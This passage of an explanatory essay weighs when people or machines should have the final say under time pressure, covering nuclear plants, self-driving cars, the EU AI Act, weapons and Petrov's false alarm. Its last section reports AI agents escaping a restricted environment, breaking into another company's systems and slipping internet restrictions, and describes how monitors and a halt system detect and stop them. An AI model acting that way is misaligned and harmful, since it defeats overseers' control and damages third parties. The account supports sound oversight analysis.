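Such a calculation can depend on penalties that people adjust to get an acceptable result. Balachandran and Atkins set theirs by hand, changing them until the software behaved as they wanted. In one version, a runway overrun counted 250 times as much as an unnecessary takeover. In another, a tail strike counted only twice as much as an unnecessary takeover, and the software handed control back to the pilot while a tail strike was still a danger.

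#### The worst errors are too rare to count

The average harm from a false alarm may depend on a disaster that has not happened yet. Suppose that most false alarms do 1 unit of harm, but one in 10,000 causes a crash that does 10,000 units, as much as 100 misses. The average is then 2 units instead of 1. A company that had seen 3,000 false alarms without a crash could not rule out a crash rate of 1 in 1,000, which would make the average 11. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, had this kind of flaw, since its false alarms could cause a crash.

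One alternative is to limit the probability of a disaster instead of assigning a number to its severity. In a second version of their software, Balachandran and Atkins set the permitted probability of a tail strike to zero, and the software then kept control until the danger had passed. A limit avoids arguments about how bad a disaster would be, but someone still has to choose the limit and estimate the probability, and that estimate may be based on very few events. Sheridan and Parasuraman also considered criteria other than expected value.

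#### The person and the machine may fail together

A designer may have a person check the machine, hoping that each will catch dangers the other misses. If the machine misses 5% of dangers, the person misses 25% and their errors are independent, both miss the same danger only 1.25% of the time. But fog can hide a danger from a driver and a camera at the same time. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between their misses, both miss 4.1% of dangers, so the person catches less than a fifth of the machine's misses instead of three-quarters. Inagaki and Sheridan similarly assume that the machine's errors about the traffic are independent of its errors about the driver.

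*Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a machine and a person who watch partly correlated signals. Designers usually choose the alert threshold that works best for the machine alone, but in the analysis a different threshold worked best for the machine and the person together. Performance depended strongly on how the person used the alerts.

Machines of the same type also tend to make the same errors, so a single software fault can affect a hundred cars at once, whereas a hundred drivers will rarely make the same mistake on the same morning. Even if the average harm is the same, simultaneous failures could overwhelm hospitals or repair crews.

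#### People change once the machine is there

The criterion uses fixed error rates for the person, but a machine can change them. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, the students had to brake themselves. They had no alert in the first three trials, but in the next seven they received an immediate alert when they needed to brake. In the eleventh trial the alert failed, and the students braked significantly later. They had apparently begun to wait for the alert instead of watching the car.

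The type of error the machine makes also matters. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), people respond less to alerts as false alarms become more common, and rely less on the absence of an alert as misses become more common. Changing the machine's threshold therefore changes the person's behaviour as well as the machine's error rates.

Such changes can reverse the result. In the first example, an untrained person with five seconds to respond misses 17% of dangers and is the better choice. If relying on an alert slows that person's median response from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, they miss 31% of dangers when the alert fails, which is above the 25% at which the machine becomes the better choice. A designer who measured drivers before installing the alert would wrongly count on them as a backup. The measurements have to come from people who have worked with the machine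 long enough to rely on it.

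## Who has the final say in law and practice, and why?

A designer can calculate whether a person or a machine would do less harm, but legislators, regulators and companies decide who may act. Rules for nuclear plants and cars are mostly based on time, and give a task to a person only if they can finish it before the deadline. For AI systems and weapons, the rules are mostly based on responsibility, and require that someone can oversee the machine and answer for what it does. The two approaches conflict when the responsible person has too little time to act.

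### When can a nuclear plant count on its operators?

The owner of a nuclear plant has to show the regulator that the plant would withstand a long list of accidents. Some responses are automatic, and the control-room crew carries out the others. The owner may count on the crew only if the time available is longer than the time required. Engineers use a model of the accident to calculate the time available, such as how long the reactor takes to lose too much cooling water. The time required is the crew's response time plus the time to complete the action. The owner estimates the time required step by step, then checks the estimate with real crews in a simulator.

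The time operators need to act and the time they have are both uncertain, so regulators want a margin between them. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on backups for digital safety systems, reviewers look more closely at a manual action if the margin is less than 30 minutes. The association of Western European nuclear regulators (WENRA) sets reference levels for existing reactors that require automatic or passive systems to cope without operator action for the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. The owner has to justify any exception.

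Published curves show how quickly the chance of failure falls as the crew gets more time. The best known, from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), plots the probability that a control-room crew has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event against the time since the alarm.

| Time since the alarm | Crew has not diagnosed the event | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
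| 1 minute | About 100% | – |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 1% to 100% |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |
| 60 minutes | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.3% |

Suppose the crew must restore cooling within 40 minutes of the alarm, and opening the valves takes 10 minutes. The crew then has 30 minutes for the diagnosis, and the chance of failure is 0.1%. If the valves are in a distant building and take 20 minutes to open, only 20 minutes remain for the diagnosis, and the chance of failure rises to 1%.

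Up to half an hour, the curve closely resembles the one used earlier for drivers. If the median crew takes 5 minutes and the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6, then 12% of crews need more than 10 minutes, 1% more than 20 and 0.14% more than 30. After an hour, this formula predicts a failure rate of 0.002%, but the *Handbook* gives 0.01%.

A good reason to be more pessimistic about long delays is that more time helps a slow crew but may not help one that has settled on the wrong explanation. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators cut back the flow within minutes because they believed there was too much water in the system. In fact, water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, and they didn't stop the leak for more than two hours.

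The curve rests largely on expert judgement, because serious accidents are too rare to provide the data, and the ranges in the table are very wide. A fixed half hour is also crude, because crews can reliably do some well-practised tasks in five minutes, while two hours may not be enough for an unfamiliar one, as Three Mile Island showed. But the convention is easy to check, and it requires designers to automate any urgent action before they consider how good the operators are.

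### How long must a car wait for its driver?

UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to cars that drive themselves on motorways, also gives the driver time to respond. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. With the spread of takeover times assumed earlier, about 0.7% of drivers would need longer. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer at once without waiting for the driver. The driver therefore has the final say over a planned handover, and the car has it in an emergency.

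The United States has gone further for ordinary cars. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a safety standard, number 127, that requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians. The cars must warn the driver and brake if the driver doesn't. In tests, they must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Existing systems, which have not had to meet this standard, have roughly halved rear-end crashes.

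The rule's future is uncertain. A 2024 amendment, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, clarified the warning requirements and corrected one pedestrian test but left the main duty in place. Carmakers challenged the rule in court. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the transport department reviews the rule. In March 2026 the deadline for carmakers was still September 2029, but the department told the court it was preparing to propose amendments to parts of the standard.

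### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, law enforcement and sorting emergency patients. Developers must design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

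Under the article, the overseer must be able to, among other things, understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The design must let the system halt in a safe state. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

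None of this is binding yet. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It adds that systems on the market before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

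Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for the overseer to respond. Lawmakers avoided some of the hardest cases, because the oversight duty does not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws, and the Act exempts military systems altogether. But a hospital's triage software or an electricity grid's control system could leave its overseer only seconds to respond. Walter, a critic interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, when it brings its own problems.

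Much depends on how courts and standards bodies interpret "effectively". They could adopt the test used in the nuclear industry and accept a stop button as oversight only if the maker has shown that ordinary users notice the problem and press the button in time. Without such a test, a maker could formally comply by adding a button that nobody can use before the harm is done.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

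American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though it is often described as keeping a "human in the loop". The 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects and attacks targets by itself.

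Most new weapons of this kind need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people on board against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one are exempt. An operator must supervise an exempt weapon, which may select objects as targets but not people. The policy therefore allows for time pressure, although it starts from human judgement. The exemption also applies where supervision is hardest, as shown when Patriot crews shot down allied aircraft.

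In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and limit how long and over what area other autonomous weapons may operate.

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American promise is broader than this joint statement because it also covers the people who interpret warnings of an attack. None of these commitments is a treaty, and no country can inspect another's command system to check compliance.

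*The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) describes Soviet plans for an almost fully automatic system that would launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The version the military built, called Perimeter, left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Perimeter may also have given the leaders more time, because they had less reason to launch at the first warning if they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths.

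### What Petrov did

The best-known example used to argue for keeping people in the decision chain is a false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow when the Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile. The system soon reported four more and gave its warning the highest level of reliability.

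Petrov had only minutes, because a missile from the United States would arrive in about half an hour and the leadership needed time to decide. He reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. But the radar could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon, and he recalled giving himself no better than even odds of being right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

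His argument about the number of missiles was good. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would involve so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A report of five missiles then makes the odds of a false alarm, relative to a real attack, 50 times higher than before. The computer counted the launches but could not assess whether such a small attack was plausible.

The case proves that a person can reject a machine's false alarm for reasons its designers left out, but not how often people would do so. Like Autoland's first emergency landing, it is a single success that people retell because it ended well. The crew of the *Vincennes* also had a computer display and only minutes to decide, and they made the wrong judgement even though the display was correct.

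Similar cases add limited evidence about how well people judge warnings. American officers dismissed false warnings in 1979, when a training scenario appeared on live screens, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. But no warning of a nuclear attack has ever been real, so an officer who called every warning false would have a perfect record. In signal detection terms, we know the false-alarm rate of a few people but not their hit rate, which is how often they would recognise a real attack.

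It is also unclear how close the world came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and the superiors he reported to might have waited for the radar themselves. A machine could have followed the same rule of not acting until a second source agreed, just as the revised software on the Boeing 737 MAX does not act when its two sensors disagree. But the machine's designers would have had to foresee the need for the rule, and waiting for radar would have used up several of the leaders' remaining minutes.

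### Does a person make the decision accountable?

People who want humans to decide usually add a moral argument to the practical one. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander could not predict what it would do, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that using such a weapon would therefore be wrong. Human Rights Watch has made a similar argument in its campaign for a ban.

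One reply is that the law can assign responsibility in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, and a company is responsible instead. The person becomes responsible again only after the car has signalled them to take over and given them time to respond. The Act therefore makes responsibility depend on whether the person has had time to respond, which Article 14 does not. Sparrow could still object that fining a company is not the same as blaming someone for a killing. That objection is stronger for war crimes than for car crashes, where victims mainly need compensation and safer cars.

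The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks that keeping a person in charge can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on the operators, although a light on the control panel had misled them about the state of a valve.

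In 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had designed the car to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, and had disabled the carmaker's own automatic braking while the test system was driving. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

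The alarm alone did not give Vasquez a fair chance to prevent the crash, but her job was to watch the road, and the investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone. The local police judged that an attentive driver could have stopped. Elish's critics can fairly say that an operator who takes some of the blame is not always a scapegoat. The investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency. That failure contributed to the crash too, but only Vasquez's led to a conviction.

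In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies can then make a bad algorithm look acceptable and shift blame to front-line staff. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and show evidence that staff can oversee it.

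Defenders of human control can accept much of this while arguing that the person should have a better role instead of being removed. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, and its actions must be traceable to someone who understands it and accepts their role. Control, in their view, doesn't require someone to press a button at the last moment. An air force that installs automatic ground-collision avoidance could meet this standard, even though the pilot does nothing during the final second.

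When there is very little time to act, the best way to reconcile human judgement and automatic control seems to be for a person to set the limits within which the machine acts, and to answer for that choice. This works less well when nobody foresaw the situation, because the person who set the limits is no longer there to notice that they don't fit. If there are minutes to spare, as there were for Petrov, that is a reason to keep someone who can still overrule the machine.

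### Who can stop a running AI model?

AI companies now face the same choice inside their own research centres, where models work for hours on tasks that nobody follows step by step. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new rules for responding to warnings. Automatic detectors watch the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automatic investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

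This rule sets a low threshold for stopping because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, but it still relied on someone to act. In September a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's admission that this led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported the delay as US lawmakers were pushing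 for AI "kill switches".

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes in detail the central halt system, also called Control Room, that the company introduced in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents it as one of several layers of protection, along with restricted environments, tests of the model's behaviour and monitoring. Every research job receives an identification number. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After someone or something withdraws permission, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh.

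Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) explains that a monitoring system can itself order a stop, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that researchers can too.

| Step | Automatic or human |
|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious activity | Automatic |
| Investigating an alert | Automatic at first, then human |
| Ordering a stop | Either |
| Cutting off the model's output | Automatic, within 35 seconds |
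| Cutting off output if Control Room itself fails | Automatic |

The system does not depend on the research job to shut itself down, so it should prevent a repeat of the technical failure in September. It would not by itself have prevented the confusion, because the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. If staff make that decision, the nuclear comparison of time available and time required still applies. The alert can take up to 30 minutes, the staff's response 30 minutes and the halt 35 seconds, or about an hour in total. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An hour would have been ample in that case, but a model that could do serious damage within minutes would leave staff no time to act.

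For such cases, the monitoring system would have to order the stop and let people decide whether to restart. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September, recommend a system that alerts the person on call and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A slow reviewer then delays research instead of prolonging a breach. This arrangement suits research jobs because a mistaken pause usually wastes only time and computing power. Cutting off a model that hospitals or power companies were using could itself cause harm.

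Frequent false alarms could still undermine the arrangement by causing approval fatigue. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.
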